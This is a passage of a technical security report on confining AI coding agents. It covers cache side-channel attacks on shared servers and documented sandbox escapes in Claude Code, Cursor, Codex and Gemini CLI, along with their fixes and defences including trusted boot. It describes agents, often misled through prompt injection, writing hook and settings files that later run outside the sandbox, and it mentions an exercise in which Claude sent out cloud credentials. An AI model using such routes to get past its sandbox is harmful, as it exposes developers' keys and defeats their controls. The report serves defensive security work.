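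Network delays vary by anything from a few microseconds to a few milliseconds, and the difference between a fast read and a slow one is only a few nanoseconds. The attack therefore arranged the cache so that one fast or slow read caused a long series of further fast or slow reads, and repeated the whole process. If each read differs by δ and the attack adds up *n* of these differences, then the total difference is *n*δ. Suppose that the clock's typical error is σ and that the attacker combines *k* measurements, which reduces the error to about σ/√*k*. The attacker can tell a 0 from a 1 roughly when

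*n*δ > σ/√*k*

The researchers measured a typical total difference of 1.17 milliseconds, which corresponds to *n* = 234,000 if δ is 5 nanoseconds. A coarser clock makes σ larger, and the attacker can compensate by increasing *n* or *k*. This slows the attack, but no particular level of coarseness stops it.

With this method, the attack stole a login token from another program at up to 12 bits per second, 360 times the 2021 rate. At 12 bits per second, reading a 200-byte token (1,600 bits) takes about 133 seconds. At the 2021 rate of 120 bits per hour, it takes a little over 13 hours.

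About 0.8% of the bits were wrong, or 13 errors in a token of that length, and a server would reject a token with even one wrong bit. An attacker could read each bit three times and use the majority value, which would still take under seven minutes. If the errors are independent, this leaves less than one wrong bit on average.

These are close to best-case figures. The researchers ran the tests at night on lightly loaded AMD servers and put both programs and the clock on the same chosen machine. During the day the attack was slower and failed more often. The researchers also owned the victim program, and a few intermediate tests used an internal function that customers do not have. The 2021 figure came from a local network with an assumed clock, so the factor of 360 compares results from different conditions. Getting into the same process as a victim was easy, however, because when one Workers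 program sends a request to another, Cloudflare usually starts the second in the same process.

The detector failed for two reasons. First, it moved a program only after the program's current run had ended, and the attack kept a single run going for hours. Cloudflare had accepted this delay because runs were limited to 30 seconds of processor time, in which the 2021 attack would have leaked one bit. The new attack leaks 360 bits in that time. Second, the detector divided the number of wrong guesses by a measure of how much code the program was using. Constant traffic with the remote clock raised that measure, so the attack looked like a normal program that used the network a lot.

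Cloudflare has since changed the detector to handle long runs and heavy network use. Schwarzl and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because an attacker who controls a program's network traffic can always distort a measure that depends on that traffic. The company also adopted a V8 feature that removes most of the full memory addresses the gadget needed, and in September 2025 it began protecting each customer's data with hardware keys. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the attack in the previous three years, but this is only mildly reassuring because its detector had missed the researchers' attack.

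### Finding a secret takes longer than reading it

At their published rates, all of these attacks can now read a token in minutes or less.

| Attack | Attacker's code | Memory it read | Processor tested | Rate | Time for 200 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2021 | JavaScript | same process | not comparable | 120 bits/hour | 13 hours |
| L1TF Reloaded | virtual machine | host and, on Google Cloud, other virtual machines | Intel Skylake | about 1 byte/s | 200 seconds |
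| Cloudflare, 2024–25 | JavaScript | same process | AMD Zen 2 and 3 | up to 12 bits/s | 133 seconds |
| Interrupt Injection | ordinary program | kernel | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes/s | 37 seconds |
| VMScape | virtual machine | QEMU on the host | AMD Zen 4 | 32 bytes/s | 6 seconds |

The times in the last column are simple divisions that ignore errors. Errors matter most for L1TF Reloaded, which misread about half of all bytes on Google Cloud at this speed because of a defence that Google has not made public. The researchers corrected for this by checking their results. For example, the web server's key consists of two prime numbers, and a misread number is almost never prime.

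The column also leaves out the time needed to find the secret. An attacker starts without knowing where it is in memory, and a machine may have hundreds of gigabytes. In L1TF Reloaded, finding the address from which all later reads started took 10.9 of the 14.2 hours, finding the victim's virtual machine took another 2.6, and reading the key took 0.4. OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that extracting a disk-encryption key took about 18 minutes. At 32 bytes per second, reading a 32-byte key takes one second, so most of that time probably went on preparation and search too.

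A faster rate can also shorten the search. VUSec's *Training Solo* (2025) read kernel memory on recent Intel processors at up to 17 kilobytes per second, about 500 times the rate of VMScape. The low speeds of the particular attacks in the table are therefore not a limit on side channels in general.

### A laptop and a shared server

All these attacks require a clock, a secret worth reading, and hardware that the attacker and victim share. Agents on a developer's laptop and on a rented server meet these conditions to different degrees.

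On a laptop, the agent's commands always share a processor and kernel with the developer's browser and password manager. On a server, hardware sharing depends on the provider. An attacker on Workers can get into the same process as a victim almost on request, whereas a customer who rents a virtual machine has little control over who else is on the machine. A provider can also sell dedicated machines, which exclude other customers but still run the host's own software.

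An agent that can run compiled programs, as coding agents normally can, has access to a clock in both places. Such programs can read the processor's cycle counter, which is far more precise than anything a Workers program could reach. File and network rules do not restrict access to this counter. The network block that Claude Code applies by default would make it harder to send the stolen data out, but the agent could still read a local clock.

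The two cases differ most in the secrets an attacker could steal. A shared server may hold the keys of many companies, which makes a 14-hour attack worthwhile. A laptop holds one person's keys, and there is often an easier way to get them. Under Claude Code's default rules, a sandboxed command can read the SSH key from the disk, so an attacker would have no reason to time caches to get it. The side channel becomes relevant once the developer has blocked that read, or for secrets that exist only in memory, such as the contents of an unlocked password manager.

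Root makes a similar argument about personal computers in general. He thinks Spectre will probably never threaten ordinary users, because anyone who can install malicious software on a PC has simpler ways to steal data. SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities* quotes the L1TF Reloaded researchers as saying at a conference that they saw little threat to regular users and more to cloud providers, whose business is to offer "remote code execution as a service".

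Both arguments are weaker for a sandboxed coding agent. The sandbox is meant to block simpler attacks, and a laptop that runs newly written scripts and unknown packages all day is also executing other people's code. Interrupt Injection shows that an unprivileged program can still reach kernel memory on some processors. This includes other programs' data, because Linux maps nearly all of the machine's memory into the kernel's address space.

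An attacker is still unlikely to use the side channel against a laptop. The attack has to suit the exact processor, and a command that occupies every core for half an hour is easy to notice. It also only reveals data, without letting the attacker change anything. An exploit for a kernel flaw such as Copy Fail works in seconds, gives control of the machine and runs unchanged on many systems. An attacker has little reason to prefer the side channel as long as laptops go weeks without kernel patches. The two methods are much closer in value to an attacker on a well-patched server that many customers share.

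### Defences, their costs and their gaps

| Defence | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processes | slower starts, more switching between programs | processes still share the kernel, caches and predictor |
| Coarse or frozen clocks | programs lose accurate time, and often threads and shared memory | amplification, and clocks on other computers |
| No shared cores | unused capacity; a large loss of speed if hyper-threading is off | the host kernel may share the core; cores share the largest cache |
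| Memory protection keys | about 12 usable keys, which the software must manage | customers with the same key; attackers who can change keys |

Running code in separate processes is the standard defence against Spectre attacks within one program. Coding agents already do this, because each command they run is a process. The remaining risk comes from attacks that cross processes, such as Flush+Reload and Interrupt Injection. The main defence against these is to install kernel and processor updates promptly.

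Coarse clocks made sense in browsers, where the browser controls everything a web page can use. Schwarzl and colleagues conclude that a program allowed to connect to computers of its choice can always use one as a clock. Even a server 1,200 kilometres away gave them a clock accurate to hundreds of microseconds. For an agent that runs compiled code, a coarse clock would be hard to enforce and would break many of the programs that a developer needs to test.

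Keeping untrusted programs on their own cores would have stopped L1TF Reloaded if the host's kernel had also stayed off those cores. One way to keep the kernel separate is to stop one half of a core whenever the kernel runs on the other half, but Hertogh and colleagues describe the slowdown as major. They point to a research system called Quarantine, which permanently assigns the kernel and the virtual machines to different cores. Its developers have not reported its speed with more than one virtual machine. Separate cores for untrusted programs also don't prevent VMScape-style attacks, in which the host later uses a predictor that the virtual machine has trained, unless the host stays off those cores too.

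Memory protection keys let a process assign keys to regions of its memory, and the processor blocks access to any region whose key is not active. Intel and AMD processors offer 15 usable keys, and V8 leaves about 12 of them free. If Cloudflare assigned these at random, a program would share its key with one in 12 of the others, and the processor would block about 92% of attempts to read another customer's data. Cloudflare blocks most of the remaining attempts by arranging memory so that neighbouring customers never have the same key. The V8 feature it adopted at the same time is meant to keep a program from addressing memory beyond its neighbours.

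Code that can run arbitrary machine instructions can change which keys are active. Workers customers supply only JavaScript and WebAssembly, a restricted format for compiled code, so they would first need to exploit a flaw in V8. A coding agent that compiles and runs a C program can already run arbitrary machine instructions, so keys would not confine it.

The defence that worked best in these studies, which the table omits, was removing customers' memory from the host kernel's map. AWS had done this before anyone had designed L1TF Reloaded. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes the company's policy of limiting what customers share, even where nobody knows of a practical attack. Hertogh and colleagues rate the defence's performance overhead as low. However, it is hard to decide what counts as sensitive, and the kernel must keep its own data in the map, so that data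 can still leak.

A developer can apply the same idea by keeping secrets off the machine where the agent runs. Schwarzl and colleagues discuss LeakLess, a system in which a separate module holds the secrets and adds them to outgoing requests, so the customer's program never has them in memory. Programmers have to mark each secret by hand, and LeakLess does not help when the program must work on the secret data. For example, an agent that repairs a private repository has to read the code, which puts it in the memory of the machine that runs the agent's commands.

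## Configuration flaws reproduced in shipped coding agents

An attacker who can get a coding agent to write one file in the right place may not need a kernel exploit or a side channel. The agent writes the file in the workspace, which the sandbox rules allow. Later, a program outside the sandbox, such as the developer's code editor or the agent's own launcher, reads the file and runs a command from it with all the developer's rights. The kernel enforces every sandbox rule correctly, but no sandboxed process does anything the rules forbid.

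Two security companies reproduced such flaws in widely used products. In April 2026, *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber) reported them in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In July, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported seven findings in the code editor Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Kalendarov's team works for Cymulate, which sells simulated attacks for testing a company's defences, and Cohen's team works for Pillar Security, which sells a product that tracks what agents write on developers' machines. Both companies benefit if readers worry about these flaws, but Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI have fixed several of them, so the evidence for those doesn't come only from the companies that reported them.

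### Rule files and command files

Rule files hold the sandbox's rules, such as whether it is on, which folders commands may write to, and which commands may run outside it. If an agent can change a rule file, the next session may start with a weaker sandbox or none. Command files, such as a hooks file, a VS Code task file, or a Git setting that names a helper program, make another program run a command. If an agent changes a command file, the sandbox's rules stay the same, but the other program runs the command outside the sandbox.

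In February 2026, Kalendarov's team reported to OpenAI that Codex's file-editing tool could create a Codex settings file without the user's permission in projects that didn't have one. An attacker could use the new file to turn the sandbox off, stop all permission requests and hide the warning that Codex would otherwise show. Alternatively, the attacker could leave the sandbox on and set a notification command, which Codex runs outside the sandbox after each of the agent's turns. A developer who checked the settings would then see that the sandbox was on.

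The distinction affects which fixes can work. A vendor knows which files hold its own sandbox's rules and can protect all of them, but nobody has a complete list of command files, because any program on the developer's machine may read a file in the project folder and act on it.

An agent can also write a file either by running a shell command, which the kernel restricts, or by using a built-in editing tool. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's editing tools run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. A vendor has to protect a sensitive file against both methods. The Codex flaw was in an editing tool, while the best-documented flaw in Claude Code was in the restrictions on shell commands.

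### The missing settings file in Claude Code

Claude Code reads two settings files from a folder inside each project, one for the project and one for the developer's local preferences. Either file can contain hooks. According to *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the Linux sandbox always made the local file read-only but protected the project file only if it already existed when the sandbox started. If it didn't exist, sandboxed commands could create it, because they could write to the folder.

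Most projects have no such file, because Claude Code creates one only when somebody configures settings for the project. In those projects, hostile code inside the sandbox could create the file and put a hook in it. The file stayed on disk after the session ended, and every time the developer later started Claude Code in that project, it read the file and ran the hook with the developer's full rights, without asking. Sandboxing the new session would not have helped, because Claude Code runs hooks outside the sandbox.

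Anthropic protected the settings file rather than its path. Its rule stopped sandboxed programs from changing an existing file but did nothing when the file was missing. A missing settings file means that the project has no hooks of its own, so an attacker could add hooks by creating one. Anthropic needed a rule that stopped sandboxed programs from controlling what Claude Code would find at that path, whether or not a file was already there.

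Version 2.1.2 of Claude Code fixed the flaw. OSV's *GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's advisory, adds that users with automatic updates received the fix automatically, but does not describe the change to the code. Kalendarov and colleagues had recommended protecting the path whether or not the file exists, for example with an empty placeholder, or making the whole settings folder read-only. They also pointed out that users of older versions could protect themselves by creating an empty settings file before starting the sandbox, so that the launcher's existence check succeeds.

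Anthropic shipped the fix 16 days after receiving the report on 5 January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* record listed no known exploitation on 6 February, but that was two months before Kalendarov's team published the details.

A rule in Anthropic's current software also depends on whether a path exists, but it fails safely. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that on Linux the company's sandbox runtime ignores permission to write to a path that doesn't exist yet. Skipping this rule only withholds access, whereas skipping a rule that denies access would be unsafe. As a result, a developer who runs all of Claude Code inside the runtime on a new machine first has to create the tool's configuration paths.

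### The hook that Cursor borrowed

Pillar's series includes a similar flaw in Cursor, CVE-2026-48124. For compatibility, Cursor can read hooks in Claude Code's format. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen (2026) had Cursor's sandboxed agent create Claude Code's local settings file and register a command to run at the end of the agent's turn. When the turn ended, Cursor ran the command outside the sandbox with the user's rights. His command opened the calculator, but it could have run any program.

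Claude Code always protected this file from its own sandboxed commands, but Cursor copied the format without the protection. Cohen suggests that developers tend to treat compatibility features as harmless and concentrate their security work on the product's own configuration folder.

The attack on Cursor was also faster than the one on Claude Code, which took effect only after a restart. Cursor ran the hook as soon as the agent finished its turn, so the developer had little chance to notice the new file first. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) warns that a malicious project could also arrive with the file already in it, so the agent wouldn't have to write anything. The flaw has a severity score of 8.5 out of 10, and Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0.

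Cohen's test shows what happens once the agent has written the file, but not how often an attacker could get an agent to write it. His prompt openly asked the agent to run a single command and then reply with a fixed phrase, whereas a real attacker would have to hide the request in something like a project's README file. Kalendarov and colleagues likewise assume that hostile code is already running in the sandbox. This is the right assumption for testing a sandbox, but it means the tests don't measure how likely an attack is.

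### Pillar's other findings

Cohen and colleagues sort their seven findings into four failure modes.

| Product | Cause | Failure mode | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | ran hooks from a settings file the agent could write | project configuration that is really code | fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | its Python extension ran a copy of Python that the agent had altered | project configuration that is really code | fixed |
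| Cursor | protected Git's folder by its usual name, though Git accepts others | project configuration that is really code | fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | the editor ran a task from a file the agent had written | project configuration that is really code | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | the macOS sandbox allowed everything not on a list of forbidden actions | incomplete list of forbidden actions | Google lowered the severity |
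| Codex | approved a Git command by its name, whatever its arguments | "safe" commands | fixed in 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | the agent could send requests to Docker's background service | privileged local services | fixed |

The altered copy of Python shows how broad the category of command files is. Python projects often keep their own copy of the interpreter in a virtual environment, a folder inside the project that an agent needs to change to install packages. Cursor's Python extension searches such folders for interpreters and runs the ones it finds, so the altered copy could run without the developer running the project or opening a suspicious file.

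In the other Git flaw in Cursor, the sandbox's rules covered only a folder with Git's usual name. Git lets a project keep its records in a folder with a different name and point to it, so an agent could set up a working Git folder that the rules did not cover. Cursor's Git extension, which ran outside the sandbox, then read that folder's settings and ran a helper program specified in them.

Cohen and colleagues summarise the series by saying that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later use. That description fits the first four rows of the table better than the others. Antigravity's macOS sandbox had incomplete rules, an ordinary sandbox fault. With Docker, the agent could directly request work from a service with more rights than its own. Codex mistakenly judged commands by name, although Git commands that normally only display information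 have options that can write files or start other programs. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* goes too far in reporting that the researchers "never touched the sandbox itself".

These flaws need different fixes. Blocking writes to configuration files would not have closed the route through Docker. To close it, the sandbox has to block the agent from contacting the Docker service at all, which also prevents the agent from starting the databases and test servers that many projects run in containers.

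### The dispute over severity

Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but lowered their severity. It reasoned that they are hard to exploit because the attacker has to deceive the developer or rely on the developer trusting a project that contains hidden instructions. The Next Web, citing the news site Neowin, reports that Google did not patch either flaw.

In February, OpenAI had closed the report on Codex's settings for a related reason, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the settings file required the user's approval. Kalendarov and colleagues replied that the injected prompt was only a means of delivery, and that Codex asked for no approval if the settings folder did not exist yet. They say OpenAI never answered this point. OpenAI does not dismiss every finding that depends on a misled agent, however. It fixed the Git command flaw that Pillar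 later publicised and paid a bounty for it as a high-severity bug.

Google's argument about likelihood is reasonable, because the attack works only if someone puts the instructions where the agent will read them and the model follows them. A developer who trusts a malicious project may also run its tests or build scripts in an ordinary terminal, and then the attacker doesn't need a flaw in the agent's sandbox.

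But developers use sandboxes so that they can work on code they have not fully checked. According to The Next Web's summary, Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned project is an everyday risk with these tools. Anthropic's internal exercise, in which Claude sent out cloud credentials, also suggests that misleading an agent can be easy, at least with a well-designed prompt. Low likelihood is a good reason to fix other flaws first, but a poor reason to leave a sandbox flaw open, because the sandbox is there for when the model has already been misled.

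Kalendarov's team also reported flaws in Gemini CLI to Google in January and, 90 days later, had received neither a fix nor a decision. In one, the sandbox's container could write to the settings folder in the user's home directory, so a planted hook would run in every project the developer opened with Gemini CLI, not just the one where the attack began. The folder also held the user's Google login token, which code in the container could read and send out without waiting for a restart.

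### A shared folder on Windows

CVE-2026-35603, in the Windows version of Claude Code, involved the settings file that administrators use to set rules for everyone on a machine. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-35603 Detail*, Claude Code loaded this file from a folder inside ProgramData, where Windows programs keep data for all users. By default, any user can create folders there. Claude Code's folder did not exist until someone created it, and the program did not check who had created it. An ordinary user could therefore create the folder and add a settings file, which Claude Code would then load for everyone else.

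In this attack, one user of a shared Windows machine targets another, so it does not involve an agent escaping its sandbox. The victim has to start Claude Code after the attacker has planted the file. If the victim is an administrator, the attacker gains administrator rights. OSV's *GHSA-5cwg-9f6j-9jvx* (2026) lists a severity of 7.3 under an older scoring system and 5.4 under a newer one.

The Windows flaw nonetheless involves the same error as CVE-2026-25725 and the Codex report. In all three, the program trusted a location that did not exist by default, so whoever created it first could decide what it contained. An agent under an attacker's control could also have exploited the Windows flaw, since Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows. The agent would already have had the rights of the user running it, so it would have gained only the rights of other users.

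Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code version 2.1.75. According to a second article by the researchers who found it, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber's *CVE-2026-35603* (2026), the company moved the configuration file to Program Files, where only administrators can write. The move broke installations that companies managed through the old location, so Anthropic emailed affected customers beforehand. In June, the article reported the same weakness in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. Cursor had given no verdict after five months, OpenAI had confirmed the problem without committing to a fix, and Google planned only to change its documentation.

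### Blocking writes to configuration files

The most direct fix is to stop the agent from writing to configuration files anywhere, including in the workspace. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team, treats this as mandatory. It says developers should not be able to approve an exception when the agent asks, and should have to edit such files by hand. If Claude Code and Cursor had followed this rule, neither CVE-2026-25725 nor an agent's use of CVE-2026-48124 would have been possible.

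Anthropic's sandbox runtime now does part of this by default. It blocks writes to a project's Git hooks, Git settings, list of outside tools, and custom commands and agents, and to shell startup files.

These blocks interfere with ordinary work. A sandboxed agent cannot add a remote repository, because Git stores the address in its settings. It also cannot install the checks that many teams run before each commit if the installer puts them in Git's hooks folder. NVIDIA also counts the project's written instructions to the agent as configuration, so developers would have to update those themselves instead of leaving it to the agent.

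Vendors can reduce the damage with more precise rules. Developers sometimes use a Git worktree, a second working copy that shares its records with the main one. An agent working there can commit only if it can write to the main copy's Git folder. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code allows writes to that folder but not to the hooks and settings inside it. The runtime also has an option that lets the agent change Git's settings, for developers willing to accept the risk.

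Some workarounds for sandbox rules open much larger gaps than the rules close. The settings suggested in *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, by the software firm makandra, run every Git command outside the sandbox. This avoids conflicts between Git and the sandbox, but it gives Git and any helper programs it starts the developer's full rights. Anthropic warns of the same danger with Docker Compose, which starts containers from a file in the project. If the developer exempts Docker Compose from the sandbox, Claude can write that file and then run the tool on it.

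The altered Python interpreter and the renamed Git folder show that no list of blocked files can be complete. Kalendarov and colleagues report another such gap in Gemini CLI on Windows, which searched for a system program in the project folder before the system's own folders, so a planted program with the right name would run before the sandbox started. Build scripts are a harder problem because they consist of commands and agents have to edit them to do their job. A developer who later runs the build in an ordinary terminal will run whatever the agent wrote.

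### Rules that an administrator owns

Rule files are easier to protect than command files because they don't have to be in the project. An administrator can put the sandbox's rules where neither the agent nor the developer can change them, and have them override the project's settings. NVIDIA recommends that companies also keep a list of sensitive files that no user can unlock by approving a request.

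How well this works depends on how the product combines settings from different sources. In June 2026, Claude Code took simple on-or-off settings from the administrator but merged lists from every source, so a developer could add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, whatever the administrator had decided. By October, Claude Code ignored such additions in a project's files if the administrator required the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could also restore Claude's option to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, even when the developer had turned that option off in personal settings.

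A project can normally include its own sandbox exceptions. For example, if a team's tests need Docker Compose outside the sandbox, the team can record that once in the repository, and the setup works for everyone who downloads the project. Under an administrator's rules, Claude Code ignores the project's exceptions, so somebody has to add them elsewhere. In a large company, this may mean waiting for another department.

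A developer who works alone has no separate administrator, but he can get some of the same protection by keeping the rules in his home folder, which Claude Code's sandboxed commands cannot change by default. He loses this protection if he turns off the sandbox's file restrictions and keeps only the network limits. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command can then rewrite his personal settings and give itself more access the next time it runs. The Gemini CLI flaw had a similar effect because the container could write to the user's home settings.

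Command files remain a problem even if the administrator's rules are perfect, because VS Code does not check Claude Code's settings before it runs a task. Checking system files at startup doesn't help either, because command files are project files that developers change all the time.

### Disposable copies of the workspace

Instead of protecting individual files, a developer can give the agent a copy of the project, take back only the wanted changes and delete the rest. NVIDIA recommends creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding sandboxes on a schedule, such as once a week. Its main reason is that old sandboxes accumulate passwords and private code, but deleting the copy also removes any hook or altered interpreter the agent left there. This protects the host only if its editor and Git do not open the copy before it is deleted. A virtual machine that shares the developer's real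 project folder does not provide this protection, because the host's tools open the same files.

The developer still has to review the work he takes back from the copy. If he transfers it as Git commits, the copy's Git hooks and settings stay behind because Git does not include them in commits. But commits can include Claude Code's project settings and VS Code's task files. NVIDIA points out that a poisoned hook in a repository can affect everyone who downloads the repository, so a careless review could let the problem spread from one developer's machine to the whole team.

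A fresh copy made through Git also lacks everything Git does not track, such as installed packages, local passwords and test databases. The agent has to rebuild these for each task, or the developer has to copy them in, which puts some of the secrets back into the copy. The developer also can't watch changes appear in their usual editor or try a half-finished version without first moving it to their own machine. These drawbacks matter little for a long task that the agent does alone, but they make quick back-and-forth work awkward.

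### Approving hooks or confining them

Cohen recommends that tools ask for approval before running any hook from the workspace, and that the prompt show the command and the file that supplied it. Teams could still share hooks through their repositories, but each member would have to approve them, and an agent working overnight would stop and wait if it encountered a new one.

An approval request that names only the command can mislead the developer. The hook in Cohen's demonstration ran a script stored in the workspace, and an agent could change such a script after the developer had approved the hook. To prevent this, the tool would also have to record the script's contents and ask again after every change. For risky actions in general, NVIDIA similarly rejects approvals that remain valid for later attempts. But asking every time can lead developers to approve requests carelessly, which sandboxing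 was meant to avoid.

Kalendarov and colleagues suggest refusing configuration files created or changed during a sandboxed session. This would not affect hooks that the developer wrote, and it would not rely on a tired user's judgement. The tool would have to keep a reliable record of who wrote each file, including files that pass through Git or another program. Pillar also recommends such records, and its product is designed to keep them.

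Cohen's stronger recommendation is to run hooks under the same restrictions as the agent's other commands. The hook in Cursor would still have run, but with no more access than the agent already had. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers can get this result by running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. NVIDIA also recommends confining the whole editor. Useful hooks can stop working without the developer's rights, for instance if they show desktop notifications or fetch a password from a store outside the project. Every extension in a confined editor faces the same limits, and the developer has to grant access to each one that needs more.

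Restrictions on the agent's tools also don't cover programs that the developer starts separately. Anthropic warns that an agent with write access to the real project folder can still change code there that the developer may later run in an ordinary terminal.

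## What trusted boot adds and where it stops

A sandbox is only as trustworthy as the kernel loaded at boot. An altered kernel could accept a launcher's Landlock rules, report success, and then allow every read. Programs on the machine could not reliably detect this, because they get information about files through system calls, which the altered kernel also handles. Something that runs before the kernel therefore has to check it.

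Replacing the kernel takes root privileges or physical access, so a sandboxed agent can't do it without first escaping. But an attacker who becomes root for a few minutes through a flaw like Copy Fail can install an altered kernel or boot loader and keep control after the developer patches the flaw and restarts. Trusted boot defends against this by having each start-up stage check or record the next one before running it.

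### Secure boot, from firmware to kernel

On a typical Linux laptop, the firmware loads a small boot loader called shim, shim loads a larger one, usually GRUB, and GRUB loads the kernel. The kernel then reads the system's files, including bubblewrap and any rules an administrator has set for the whole machine.

Secure boot runs a boot stage only if it has a valid digital signature. The firmware keeps a list of accepted certificates and programs and a list of forbidden ones, and the forbidden list takes priority. Most manufacturers put Microsoft's certificates on the accepted list. According to the security company ESET, Microsoft signs each Linux distribution's shim, which contains the distribution's own certificate. Shim checks GRUB against that certificate, and GRUB checks the kernel. Ubuntu or Red Hat can therefore publish a new kernel without having Microsoft sign it.

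A signature shows who approved a program and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the program is safe. Distributions had signed the kernels that contained Copy Fail, for example. On most Linux distributions, the signature also doesn't cover the start-up options that GRUB passes to the kernel. One of these options can switch Landlock off, so a correctly signed kernel can start without the mechanism that a sandbox needs.

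### Measured boot and the extension rule

Measured boot records each stage and lets it run. Before a stage starts the next one, it computes a hash of that next stage, which is a short fingerprint of fixed length, and sends the hash to the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip or a protected part of the processor. The stages can record start-up options in the same way.

The TPM keeps these measurements in registers that software can't set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend a register, and the TPM then computes

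new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Arch Linux's *tpm2_pcrextend(1)*, the manual page for a Linux command that does this, explains that a user can extend one register several times in a single command. Nothing undoes an extension, and the registers that record start-up return to their initial value only when the machine restarts.

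Suppose a register starts at 0. The firmware measures a boot loader with hash *b*, and the boot loader measures a kernel with hash *k*:

*R*₁ = H(0 ‖ *b*)

*R*₂ = H(*R*₁ ‖ *k*)

If an attacker alters only the kernel, its hash becomes *k*′, and the honest boot loader extends the register to H(*R*₁ ‖ *k*′), which differs from *R*₂. The altered kernel starts running after that, and it can extend the register further but can't return it to *R*₁ to record a different hash.

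An attacker who alters the boot loader can make it lie about the kernel by sending any measurement *x*. But the firmware has already measured the altered loader, so the register holds *R*₁′ = H(0 ‖ *b*′). To hide the change, the attacker needs an *x* for which

H(*R*₁′ ‖ *x*) = H(*R*₁ ‖ *k*)

The two inputs begin differently for every value of *x*, so the attacker would need to find two different inputs with the same hash. With a 256-bit hash, each guess has about a one in 2<sup>256</sup> chance of matching, so a brute-force search is infeasible.

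This argument depends on the firmware having measured the boot loader correctly. Altered firmware could run the attacker's loader and report *b*. Manufacturers therefore try to protect the first code that runs, for example by putting it in memory that ordinary software can't change.

### Attestation

Measured boot protects nobody until someone reads the registers. The machine's own screen is no help, since an altered kernel can display whatever values the user expects. With attestation, another computer does the checking:

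1. The other computer, called the verifier, sends a fresh random number.
2. The TPM signs that number and the register values with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the values with the ones it expects.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying a report that the machine made before the attack. Arm's equivalent for protected virtual machines, which Airlock uses, works similarly. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, its signed report includes a hash of the virtual machine's initial state, which covers the kernel and its start-up options.

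The verifier also has to know which values to expect, and every kernel update changes them. It cannot tell from the final register value whether an update or an attacker caused the change, so machines usually also send a log of the individual measurements. The verifier applies the extension rule to the log, confirms that the result matches the signed value, and then checks each entry. It can reject a correctly signed kernel that lacks the fix for Copy Fail, even though secure boot would accept that kernel.

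A machine can also use the TPM's registers without a verifier. The TPM can store the key to an encrypted disk and release it only if the registers hold the expected values, so an altered boot loader never gets the key. Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption can work this way.

### Carrying protection to the sandbox program

An unmodified kernel can still load an altered copy of bubblewrap from the disk. A verified disk prevents this with a tree of hashes. When the disk is prepared, software hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes until one root hash remains. A signature or a measured start-up option protects the root hash. The kernel checks every block it reads against the tree and returns an error if a block has changed. For a 10-gigabyte disk with 4-kilobyte blocks and 32-byte hashes, checking a block takes at most five hash calculations.

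If the administrator's sandbox rules are on the verified disk too, an attacker with root can't alter them there without causing a hash mismatch. But the disk must be read-only, so changing one rule means building a new disk image with a new root hash. File-integrity checks are more flexible because they treat each file separately. Linux can refuse to run a program without a valid signature, or it can hash the program before running it and extend a TPM register with the result. With these measurements, attestation can cover bubblewrap as well as the kernel.

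Neither method covers everything on an ordinary developer's machine. Recent versions of macOS verify the system's own files, but an agent the developer installs and its settings are on the writable part of the disk. Most desktop Linux distributions verify only the kernel and its modules.

A valid hash or signature also doesn't show that a file is current. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that Arm's protections do not by themselves prevent someone from changing stored data or restoring an old version. An attacker might replace a signed rules file with an older one that allowed more and whose signature would still be valid. The system needs a protected record of the latest version to catch this.

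### How the boot chain has failed

In 2020 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a flaw that made the GRUB bootloader write past the end of a memory buffer when it read a malformed configuration file. The file is plain text without a signature, so an attacker with root could alter it and take over a correctly signed GRUB before the kernel started. Almost any machine that trusted Microsoft's certificate for third-party boot software was exposed, including Windows machines, because an attacker could install a vulnerable GRUB.

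The firmware therefore had to reject the old versions of GRUB even after a repaired one was published. The 150 program hashes and three certificates added to the forbidden list took up about a third of the space that machines typically reserve for it.

BlackLotus, malware discovered in 2023, exploited known flaws in old Windows boot loaders. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026), the malware bypassed secure boot on fully patched Windows 11 machines because Microsoft had not yet revoked those loaders. The revocations that followed also strained the forbidden list.

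Developers responded to both cases by revoking versions instead of individual programs. In the Linux scheme, each component carries a number that rises with every security fix, and shim refuses any component whose number is too low. One number can replace a long list of hashes. But shim versions released before the scheme don't enforce it.

ESET found that firmware still accepted many such shims. In February 2026, it reported 11 of them, all signed by Microsoft, to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities. They came from old Linux distributions, disk-wiping and diagnostic tools, and software for Finland's school-leaving examinations.

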